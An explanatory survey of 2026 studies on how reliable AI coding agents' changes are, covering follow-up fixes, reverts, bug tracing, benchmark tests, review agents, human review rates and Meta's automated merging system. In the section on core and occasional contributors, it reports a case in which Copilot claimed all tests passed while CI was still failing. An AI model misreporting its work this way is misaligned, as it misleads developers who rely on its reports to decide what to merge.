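Part of the gap may reflect when projects correct a change. A correction counts as a follow-up fix only if it comes after the merge, so a project that merges agents' changes quickly and asks for corrections in new pull requests will have more fixes to count. Across all projects, the agents' merges that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and had fewer review comments than the rest, which fits this explanation. But within the same project, review time made no significant difference, and merges with more comments were more likely to need a fix.

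The number of commits predicted follow-up fixes more clearly. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of a follow-up fix, after adjustment for the number of files.

### Who made the repairs

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also recorded who opened each verified fix. Of the 263 fixes to the wider group of agent merges, the agent that made the original change opened 69.6%, a person 27.4% and a different agent 3.0%. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own work, while Codex opened 59%. People opened 89.1% of the 110 fixes to people's merges.

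"The same agent" here means the same product. The study would count a fix by Devin the same way whether Devin found the fault itself or a developer found it and told Devin what to repair, so the figures don't show who noticed the problem.

Agents wrote most of the code in the fixes they submitted. Excluding Codex, whose commits usually aren't marked as an agent's, 76.4% of these pull requests contained only commits attributed to an agent. The true share may be higher because the researchers counted unmarked commits as human.

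### Reverts

A project can also undo a bad change with a revert, a new commit that reverses an earlier one. Reverts are easier to count than follow-up fixes because the new commit usually names the one it undoes. However, counting them misses most small faults. The sales program's maintainer, for example, would probably correct the report heading rather than undo the whole fix to the month filter. Projects also revert working code, such as when they no longer want a feature.

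In their census of public repositories, Khosravani and Mockus compared how often projects reverted agents' commits and people's commits. They did this for three agents, including Aider, an open-source tool that developers run in a terminal:

| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | People's commits reverted in the same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
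| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |

Claude Code's revert rate was 32% lower than people's, or about five fewer reverts per 1,000 commits, while OpenHands' was 34% higher. Khosravani and Mockus suggest OpenHands' rate may be higher because developers often use it in new projects, where they try things out and discard them.

These are mostly commits that went directly into a repository. A developer who uses Aider or Claude Code interactively can test an edit and discard it before committing, so a bad edit never enters the history and nobody has to revert it. A low revert rate could therefore reflect the developer's checking as much as the agent's skill.

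### Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it

The SZZ method, named after its three inventors' initials, looks for the commits that introduced bugs. It first finds bug fixes by searching for commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "bug". It then uses Git's history to find the earlier commit that last edited the lines each fix changed or deleted, and treats that commit as the cause of the bug.

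Suppose the file with the month filter has this history:

| Commit | Author | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | changes the dates that `month_bounds` returns |
| 2 | person | corrects a spelling mistake elsewhere in the file |
| 3 | person | restores `month_bounds`, with the message "Fix report heading" |

SZZ traces the line that commit 3 restored to commit 1, the last commit to change it, and correctly attributes the bug to the agent. A cruder version that checks only files would attribute the bug to commit 2, the last commit to change the file before the fix.

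Even the line-level version misses some bugs. If an agent leaves out the "No sales" message for an empty month, the fix may only add lines, leaving no old line to trace. SZZ can also trace a bug to the wrong commit if the fix includes unrelated edits.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, applied the line-level version to popular Python repositories. They divided the time between the first and last agent pull request in each repository into quarters. From each quarter they took equal numbers of merged pull requests by agents and by people, 2,275 of each in total. They counted how many contained at least one commit that SZZ flagged as the source of a later bug.

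Agents had the lower rate in all four quarters, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (*p* = 0.021), and even then it was negligible in size. Running four tests makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance, and the usual correction for this would require a *p*-value below 0.0125, which no quarter had. The study therefore gives little reason to think that agents cause fewer bugs, though it also found no sign that they cause more.

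The SZZ software that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues used could have hidden a real difference. In an earlier test, 39% of the commits it flagged had caused a bug, and it found 67% of the commits that had caused one. If 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of people's introduced a bug, which are roughly the rates of verified follow-up fixes, SZZ with that level of error would flag about 5.6% of agents' merges and 4.7% of people's. The ratio would shrink from 1.6 to 1.2, a gap that is hard to detect in a sample of this size. Still, agents looked better in all four quarters, which random error would rarely cause, so the result is some evidence against a large difference.

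Khosravani and Mockus used the cruder, file-level version. They calculated the share of people's bug fixes in which an agent had made the previous commit to the same file, then divided it by the agent's share of all commits in the project. An agent that made 20% of a project's commits, and whose commits came directly before 20% of the fixes, would have a ratio of 1. The measured ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

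These ratios count only bug fixes made by people, so they miss any mistakes that agents repair themselves. In the study of follow-up fixes, people made about 27% of the fixes to agents' merges and 89% of the fixes to people's. If these shares applied here, and agents and people introduced bugs at the same rate, the ratio would be about 0.27/0.89, or 0.3, in a project where agents made a small part of the commits. That is close to Claude Code's measured value of 0.33. The shares come from pull requests by other agents, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that an agent could have a ratio of 0.33 even if it were no more reliable than a person.

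Khosravani and Mockus checked the file-level method against line-level SZZ on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible in 99% of them. But line-level SZZ attributed only about four of those cases to an agent, so a method that always chose a person would also have agreed with it about 99% of the time. Another reason for caution is that, in the follow-up study, only about one in six agent merges with a possible fix in the same file had a verified fix.

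The census also lacked between 15% and 46% of the most recent commits, so the commit it recorded as the previous one was often wrong. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality. Among the agents, Aider had the best revert rate but the worst ratio, so at least one of these measures is a poor guide to how many bugs an agent adds.

### Warnings that stay in the code

Some faults never get fixed. To find out how long they remain, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran linters and a security scanner on the code before and after each of 302,579 commits marked as involving an AI tool. They attributed a warning to the AI if it was new and pointed to a line the commit had changed, then checked whether it still appeared in the latest version of the project.

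The commits introduced 484,366 warnings, and 22.7% of those that Liu and colleagues could track remained in the code. Age made little difference, as 21.3% of warnings less than three months old remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. This may be because developers remove many warnings soon after they appear and leave the rest.

Most of these warnings (89%) were code smells, which concern maintainability rather than bugs. They are also imprecise. Liu and colleagues inspected 99 of them by hand and found that 86% were real problems and 85% were correctly labelled as surviving or removed. A warning also counts as removed if someone deleted the file for another reason.

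Serious faults can also last for weeks. In the open-source project firecrawl, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail when it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later, so a 30-day count of follow-up fixes would have missed it.

The survival rate doesn't show whether people's code is better, because Liu and colleagues had no human group. They left one out because developers often use AI without leaving a mark, so a supposedly human group would be unreliable. They found that AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but added about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

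Other researchers have measured how long the code lasts, and their results also conflict. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Rahman and Shihab in which agents' code was later changed less often than people's, but a larger share of the changes were corrections. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite one by Popescu and others in which agents' code was less likely to survive and was changed more. Developers rewrite code for many reasons, so neither result directly measures bugs.

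### Why the results differ

The comparisons control for different things:

| Comparison | Project | Period | Type of task | Time for faults to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up fixes | compared within each repository | same months | no | 30 days for every merge |
| Reverts | people's commits from the same projects | same period | no | no |
| File-level SZZ ratio | people's commits from the same projects | same period | no | no |
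| Line-level SZZ | equal numbers from each repository | same quarter of agent use | no | only roughly, through the quarters |
| Surviving warnings | no human group | no human group | no human group | results given by age |

None of the comparisons controls for the type of task. Agents would look better than they are if they got easier work. But Khosravani and Mockus report that 43.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev added features, which is demanding work, compared with 29.4% of people's. If agents and people were equally reliable on every kind of task, and a new feature were twice as likely to need a fix as other work, this difference would make agents' overall repair rate about 1.1 times people's. That is well below the measured ratio of about 1.6, although it lies just inside the 95% interval. Even if only new features needed fixes, the ratio would be 1.46.

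These labels are broad and come from the whole of AIDev, so tasks of the same type could still differ in difficulty. Agents might get the simple features, or the ones nobody else wants to work on.

The two results cover different kinds of work. Claude Code's direct commits leaned towards maintenance, with bug-fix words in 55.4% of their messages, compared with 41.8% for people in the same projects. A developer had also often watched the agent make the change. The follow-up study mostly measured Devin and early Codex, which worked in the background and delivered pull requests. Both results could therefore be true, with supervised commits from Claude Code needing less repair than people's commits and background pull requests from other agents needing more.

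That explanation does not work for the line-level SZZ study, which also used pull requests from AIDev's five agents. However, that study covered only Python and included later versions of the agents, since its data ran until November 2025. Its noisy method and the wide interval around the follow-up result may account for the rest of the disagreement. The two studies barely conflict if the true odds ratio is near 1.1.

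Faults in recent changes have had less time to surface. This cannot explain the follow-up result, because every merge was followed for 30 days and the gap appeared on the first day. It could lower Claude Code's revert rate, since its use grew quickly in 2025 and its commits may have been newer on average than people's. The effect is probably modest if reverts come as early as follow-up fixes, half of which arrived within a week. In the SZZ study, the only significant difference was in the last quarter, when bugs had the least time to surface. Agents' changes could have looked less buggy in that quarter if their pull requests came later in it than people's.

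Unlabelled AI code affects every comparison with people. If a fifth of the supposedly human pull requests in the follow-up study were unmarked agent work with the agents' repair rate, people's true rate would be about 2.0% instead of 2.3%, and agents' merges would be about 1.8 times as likely as people's to need a fix. Mixing the groups this way shrinks the measured difference but does not reverse it, so it cannot explain why people do better in one study and agents do better in another.

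A fairer test would give agents and people the same tasks. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan such a test in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* but, despite the title, have no results yet. They will take issues that programmers resolved before 2021, restore each project's code to how it was before the fix, and ask agents to solve the same issue without seeing the project's later history. They will then run the same static analysis tools on both solutions and compare how maintenance problems would build up over successive releases.

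This design holds the project, the task and the starting code fixed, and the early cut-off keeps unlabelled agent work out of the human group. But the original fixes have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which could make the agents look better. The study also measures maintainability rather than bugs, so it could show that agents write messier code but not that their changes fail more often.

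## What do passing tests and automated reviews show?

Most of the merged changes that later needed repair had presumably passed their projects' tests first. A passing test run shows only that the code gave the expected results for the inputs someone chose to test. Suppose an agent adds a "next month" button to the sales program, with this function and these tests:

```python
def next_month(year, month):
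    return year, month + 1

def test_january():
    assert next_month(2026, 1) == (2026, 2)

def test_april():
    assert next_month(2026, 4) == (2026, 5)
```

Both tests pass, and they run every line of the function, so a test coverage tool would report 100%. But the function returns month 13 for December 2026, so the button fails whenever the owner is looking at December's sales.

A programmer could test all twelve months here. Most functions accept too many inputs to test them all, so programmers test a few and assume the rest behave the same way. A test's expected result can also be wrong, as in the UTC example.

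### Old tests and new tests

Existing tests check behaviour that someone already wanted. If they still pass unaltered after a change, the change has not broken anything they check. They rarely show that a new feature works, because nobody had a reason to test it earlier. For example, the sales program's old tests never call `next_month`.

Tests that the agent writes for its own change call the new code, but the same model wrote that code and chose the test inputs. If it didn't handle December in `next_month`, it could easily leave December out of the tests too. In the BOBA experiment, a passing run was a poor guide to whether the code was correct.

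A reviewer can learn more from a new test by also running it on the old code. A test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. If it passes on both, it does not detect the bug.

### Would maintainers merge what passes?

Many benchmarks for coding agents use tests that the agent cannot see. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 (*OpenAI's Introducing SWE-bench Verified (2024)*). Its 500 tasks come from issues in 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*). The agent writes a patch for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests on it.

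METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in March 2026 on whether maintainers would accept such patches. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told their source. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR added the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good patches were failing the tests. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

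The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed, even after METR corrected for inconsistent reviewing. For this correction, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so some of their refusals reflected differences in judgement or changed standards. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its corrected score was 50%.

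On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the correction. The exact gap is uncertain because the correction is based on only 47 human patches. Given sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, so the corrected score in the example could be between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

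The maintainers refused some patches because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not meant to detect. They refused others because the patch broke other code or did not solve the problem in the issue, and these refusals are better evidence of gaps in the tests. The problems in newer Claude models' patches tended to be less serious, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

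METR made the review easier for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a programmer would normally revise a patch after an objection. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, and the developers' own fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

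### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark a month earlier, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of those tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct fixes. Models had also seen solutions to some tasks during training.

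OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor to SWE-bench Verified, but later audited Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

METR found little sign that the tests rejected good work. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one of those issues. This does not contradict OpenAI's audit, because a maintainer can refuse a patch that works. Tests that reject correct fixes also do not weaken METR's main result, which is about patches that passed. Training on the solutions could have made the agents look better than they would on new issues, if models reproduced fixes that the projects had already accepted.

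### Do agents' pull requests contain evidence of checking?

A reviewer can also look for signs that someone checked a change, such as a test delivered with it. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, compared 1,454 agent pull requests from AIDev with the same number of human ones. They matched each pair by repository, by date and, as far as possible, by size. They expected agents' changes to lack evidence of checking more often, but found the opposite:

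| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Links to an issue | 29.7% | 11.6% |
| Includes a test file | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Has a related test, new or old (only changes to program logic) | 57.7% | 51.6% |

The figures for test files agree with the study of Java projects described earlier, in which pull requests involving agents were more likely to add tests. The last row is weaker evidence because it relies on file names. An old file called `test_months.py` could count as a related test even if it never called `next_month`. After Dautovi and Wu adjusted for issue links and size, the gap in that row fell from 6.1 to 3.1 percentage points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

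Dautovi and Wu also used a language model to judge three broader kinds of evidence, such as whether anything in the pull request showed that the change met its requirements. Agents did better here too, but the judgements were unreliable. They matched human raters' labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, below the 80% minimum the researchers had set. When the researchers reran the model on identical input, 26% to 39% of its judgements changed. In 21 of the 77 cases where the model wrote that no test had been added, the pull request contained a test file.

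The two human raters often disagreed as well, so their labels are a poor standard for judging the model. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model was partly responding to how a pull request was presented. The remaining finding is only that agents of mid-2025 included tests more often than people did in these projects, which doesn't show whether the tests were good.

### How review agents produce comments

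A review agent is an AI system that comments on a proposed change. In the simplest design, a language model reads the pull request's description and changed lines and writes its comments in one pass, each attached to a file and line. A more elaborate design has the model then look for bugs it missed and revise its comments before anyone sees them.

Some companies use several automated reviewers at once. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a system at GA technologies that runs inside a developer's coding agent before human review. It starts three types of reviewer without giving them the earlier conversation. One uses only the source code, one consults outside sources, and one selects relevant rules from the project's rule files. The developer then decides what to do with each comment.

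### How many bugs do they find?

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 174 known bugs from SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, the agents reviewed the pull request that introduced it. Another language model then judged whether any comment identified the bug and whether the other comments were useful.

| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments judged wrong, irrelevant or trivial |
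|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, with self-revision | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini, with self-revision | 28% | 52% |

Only about one comment in 20 to 30 identified the known bug. Many of the others made useful points, but a developer would have had to read them all to find the one about the bug.

The projects had merged all of these bugs, so a reviewer that found a third of them would have been useful. But the bugs come from well-known public projects, so the models may have seen the later fixes in training, which would make the reviewers look better than they are.

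*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the test with four models, three AI judges and a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. The best reviewers again found about a third of the known bugs. When they revised their own comments, the two GPT models found nearly half of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the bugs, even though the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judged the product by how useful its comments were could badly overestimate how many bugs it would catch.

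The false-alarm figures are less certain than the detection rates. In the March version, self-revision found more bugs but produced a larger share of useless comments, whereas in the November version it improved both measures for every model. The AI judges also differed in how many comments they called useful, and three expert developers who labelled 60 comments often disagreed with one another.

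The result of an automated review also depends on how the developer words the request. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that review agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what gets merged. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.2, is older than the models in the BOBA experiment, so newer review agents may find more bugs. Both versions used pull requests from the history of open-source Python projects, not changes written by today's coding agents.

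### What does it mean when developers resolve a comment?

Developers act on many of these comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted how many comments from three review agents developers had marked as resolved in 341 popular Python repositories:

| Review agent | Comments | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
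| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

The agents commented on different things, so the rates don't show which is most accurate. About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about missing or faulty code, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Copilot commented more on other ways to write the code and on documentation, and developers can often address documentation comments quickly.

"Resolved" means only that someone marked the discussion as finished on GitHub. The developer may have fixed a real bug, made a harmless change or decided to do nothing. In some cases, an AI agent marked the discussion as finished.

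A developer can also accept a bad suggestion. Suppose a review agent notices that `next_month` can return 13 and suggests this edit:

```diff
-    return year, month + 1
+    return year, month % 12 + 1
```

The new line uses the remainder after dividing the month by 12, so December now leads to month 1. The developer applies the edit and resolves the comment, and both tests still pass. But the year never changes, so the button goes from December 2026 to January 2026. The review agent found a real bug, but the comment counts as resolved even though the suggested fix was wrong.

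Unresolved comments may still be correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 the comment was incorrect. Most unresolved comments received no reply, so these proportions may not apply to them.

Convenience also seems to affect whether developers resolve a comment. They resolved 75.5% of comments with a ready-made edit and 64.6% of those without one. This is a good reason for review agents to suggest edits, but it also means a higher resolution rate may partly reflect how easy the comments are to apply.

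### Does a reviewer built on the same model miss the same faults?

A team may use one company's model both to write code and to review it. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, acknowledges that the writing agent and the reviewing agent could miss the same problems. Two experiments tested this directly.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer could not run the code and returned a final program instead of comments. Hidden tests checked the programs before and after the review:

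| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs fixed | Correct programs broken | Programs that passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |

GPT-5.5 fixed most of its own faulty programs when it reviewed them, so a model can find its own mistakes. Claude fixed a few more of GPT-5.5's faulty programs than GPT-5.5 did. When a different model reviewed Claude's programs, it was no better than Claude at fixing faults and broke more working code. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether a different model had written the code. However, contest problems fit in a single file, so they don't test whether a reviewer understands a large project.

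*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) found clearer signs of shared blind spots. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, with five planted errors in each. Separate reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 45% to 57% of the planted errors, depending on which runs Song combined. Two reviews by Claude found 30% to 43%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the code modules, a single GPT-5.4 review found only slightly more of the errors than a single Claude review (40% against 37%), and Claude's comments were more often about a planted error.

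Kleene's reviewers start without the earlier conversation. Song found little benefit from this alone, though it might be expected to make reviewers more independent. Claude scored only slightly higher in a new session than in the one where it had written the work, and the difference could be due to chance.

Song's single-author study used a program to match comments to errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Its results suggest that a second model can catch some of the errors the first one misses, but in the most successful pairing of Claude and GPT-5.4, the two reviewers together still missed 65 of the 150 planted errors.

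## How much human review do agents' changes get, and what does it catch?

Automated reviewers miss many bugs, so projects also rely on people to read changes before merging them. In popular GitHub repositories in 2025, about five in six of agents' pull requests showed no sign of human review. But in those repositories that also had pull requests from people, these got no more human review than the agents' did, so the amount of review seems to depend more on the project than on who wrote the code. It is harder to tell what reviewers catch, because many of their comments and rejections aren't about bugs, and researchers have mostly counted what reviewers wrote rather than what they missed.

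### How often reviewers leave a trace

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset:

| Recorded review | Share of agents' pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| By AI reviewers only | 22.7% |
| By people and AI reviewers | 12.0% |
| By people only | 3.9% |

The first two rows together make up the 84% with no visible human involvement.

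Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read it and approved it silently. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied 6,819 merged pull requests by four agents. In about 93% of them, the same developer had assigned the task and merged the result. If the sales program's maintainer assigns an issue to an agent, tries out the change on her own computer and finds nothing wrong, she has little reason to write a comment before merging, so the record would look the same as if she had merged the change without reading it.

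Duma and colleagues also compared agents with people in repositories where the dataset had pull requests from both. People visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. In the remaining repositories, the rate for agents works out to about 10%, so the low overall rate comes largely from projects where the dataset has no human pull requests.

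People's involvement in agents' pull requests differed from their involvement in other people's more in kind than in amount. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Such an instruction doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code, since they may have only glanced at a warning. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly says that this line of research offers little insight into how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes.

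### Core and occasional contributors

Cynthia and colleagues scored developers by how many of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed. They called roughly the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral. The peripheral developers contributed only occasionally, but most could merge the changes they had asked agents to make.

Only 22% of the merged pull requests had any review comments. Core developers commented somewhat more than occasional contributors, and they more often added their own commits before the merge (28.3% compared with 23.5%). The clearest difference was in testing, where occasional contributors merged 19.1% of their agents' pull requests without any CI checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. Some of these projects may not have had CI.

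In one case, an occasional contributor asked Copilot to convert a set of user interface tests. Copilot reported that all the tests were passing when CI was still failing. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing.

### What reviewers point out

Cynthia and colleagues also sorted a sample of 340 review comments. Faulty or missing behaviour accounted for 25% of core developers' comments and 18% of occasional contributors'. More than half of each group's comments were about how easy the code would be to understand and change, as earlier studies found for code written by people.

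The balance of topics in review comments is uncertain, though. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Haider and Zimmermann in which correctness was the most common theme in comments on agents' pull requests. A language model sorted those comments by theme, and Haider and Zimmermann checked its results against only one person's labels.

Some bugs are visible only to someone who knows code outside the change. When the agent edited `month_bounds`, the edited lines didn't show that the report page used the same function. To measure how often reviewers use such knowledge, Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing code that the change did not touch, and found one in about 6.5% of them. In Arize-ai/phoenix, for example, an agent documented one version of a function, and a reviewer pointed to another version that people used more often.

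The odds of such a reference rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern, and Farrag found no robust difference between them and agents' pull requests. The search missed many references, so the true share is probably higher than 6.5%. Many of these comments would have been advice rather than bug reports, as in the Arize example.

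### Why maintainers refuse agents' changes

Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 pull requests that projects had closed without merging, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people. These were the most common reasons, along with a few that differed between the groups:

| Main reason | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 69.0% | 62.4% |
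| The project chose another solution | 9.2% | 15.6% |
| Inactivity | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Only an experiment | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Change too large | 1.5% | 0% |
| Bug or broken compatibility | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Poor design | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Out of date | 0.7% | 5.5% |

Reviewers named a bug or broken compatibility as the main reason for refusing only six of the 545 agent pull requests. Inactivity was a common reason for rejection, largely because Devin can close its own pull requests when nobody responds. Inactivity accounted for 32% of Devin's rejections.

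*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found far more technical failures, partly because it also counted failed tests and other checks as evidence. Of 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons unrelated to code quality, such as being a duplicate or a test of the agent itself, and 33.1% had no visible reason. The 35.7% is therefore a minimum, and the share would rise to 69% if all the unexplained rejections were due to agent failures.

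### Why a merge rate is a poor measure of correctness

Devin and Codex show how misleading a merge rate can be. Peralta and colleagues' larger dataset, from which they drew their sample, has 3,380 closed pull requests by Devin and 3,989 by Codex. Applying the reasons in the sample to each agent's total gives these estimates:

| Share of all the agent's closed pull requests | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
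| Rejected | 46% | 29% |
| Rejected for a clear agent failure | 11% | 14% |
| Rejected for a reason unrelated to quality | 21% | 5% |
| Rejected with no visible reason | 14% | 10% |

These figures don't show whether Codex or Devin wrote more correct code. Codex has a much higher merge rate, but Devin does slightly better if only clear failures count, and there are enough unexplained rejections that they could reverse that order again.

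Merges are just as hard to interpret, because a merge rate counts changes that a person helped to finish as full successes for the agent. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. The agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback in 7.7% of them, and a reviewer had added commits in another 7.7%. In these cases, reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and the project's conventions rather than the main behaviour of the code.

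A further 79.1% had no revisions after feedback and no commits from a reviewer. These may have been correct from the start, or nobody may have checked them closely. Reviewers visibly helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. The difference probably reflects how projects used the two agents as well as the quality of the agents' code. A merge rate also counts every merged pull request with a bug as a success, including those that later needed a fix.

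### When changes arrive faster than people can review them

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. They reached the target about ten months later. By then, about 90% of pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work. The label does not distinguish pull requests made by background agents from those made with tools that a developer supervised.

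The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human review rose by about two thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

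He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Both kinds were about equally likely to get a human review, which fits Duma and colleagues' finding that authorship makes little difference. The AI-written ones received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

There is some evidence that agents' changes do not go through more rounds of review than people's, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds than people's code.

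He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly when human review fell. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers did not open unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These measures miss bugs that took longer to surface or that nobody has found, as well as code that is becoming harder to maintain.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines of code per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer rose by 51%, and Meta attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. If both figures cover the same diffs, each developer produced about three times as much code for colleagues to review. The share of diffs that reviewers looked at within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues do not say by how much.

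### How Meta decides which changes need a person

Meta responded with RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review and sends the rest to human reviewers. It relies partly on the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause a production incident (a fault in the running service).

One source of these changes is RACER, a Meta coding agent that carries out routine work such as removing unused code. It follows runbooks, which are prewritten instructions for particular kinds of change. A RACER change goes through these steps:

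1. RADAR checks the runbook's record. Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents and few reverts, and people must have rejected few of them. There is also a daily limit on how many of its changes RADAR can merge.
2. Fixed rules exclude certain code, including open-source code and code subject to US financial reporting law.
3. RADAR compares the change's risk score with a threshold. In one part of Meta, a change from a runbook with a strong safety record must be among the least risky 50% of diffs. For other runbooks, the limit is 20%.
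4. A language model reads the change. It must judge every edit safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single warning sign, such as a possible logic error, sends the change to a person.
5. RADAR waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject the change, and then merges it.

The rules are stricter for changes that people write. By default, authors can merge only the least risky 5% of these changes before a colleague reviews them. If a change passes further checks, RADAR drops the later review. Some purely mechanical edits skip the individual checks because Meta has already approved the program that makes the edits.

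RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

Meta chose low-risk changes for RADAR, so these results do not show that it reviews code better than people do. If those changes would have caused a fiftieth as many incidents whoever reviewed them, RADAR's figures would be the same even if its review step caught nothing. A fair comparison would need people to review equally low-risk changes.

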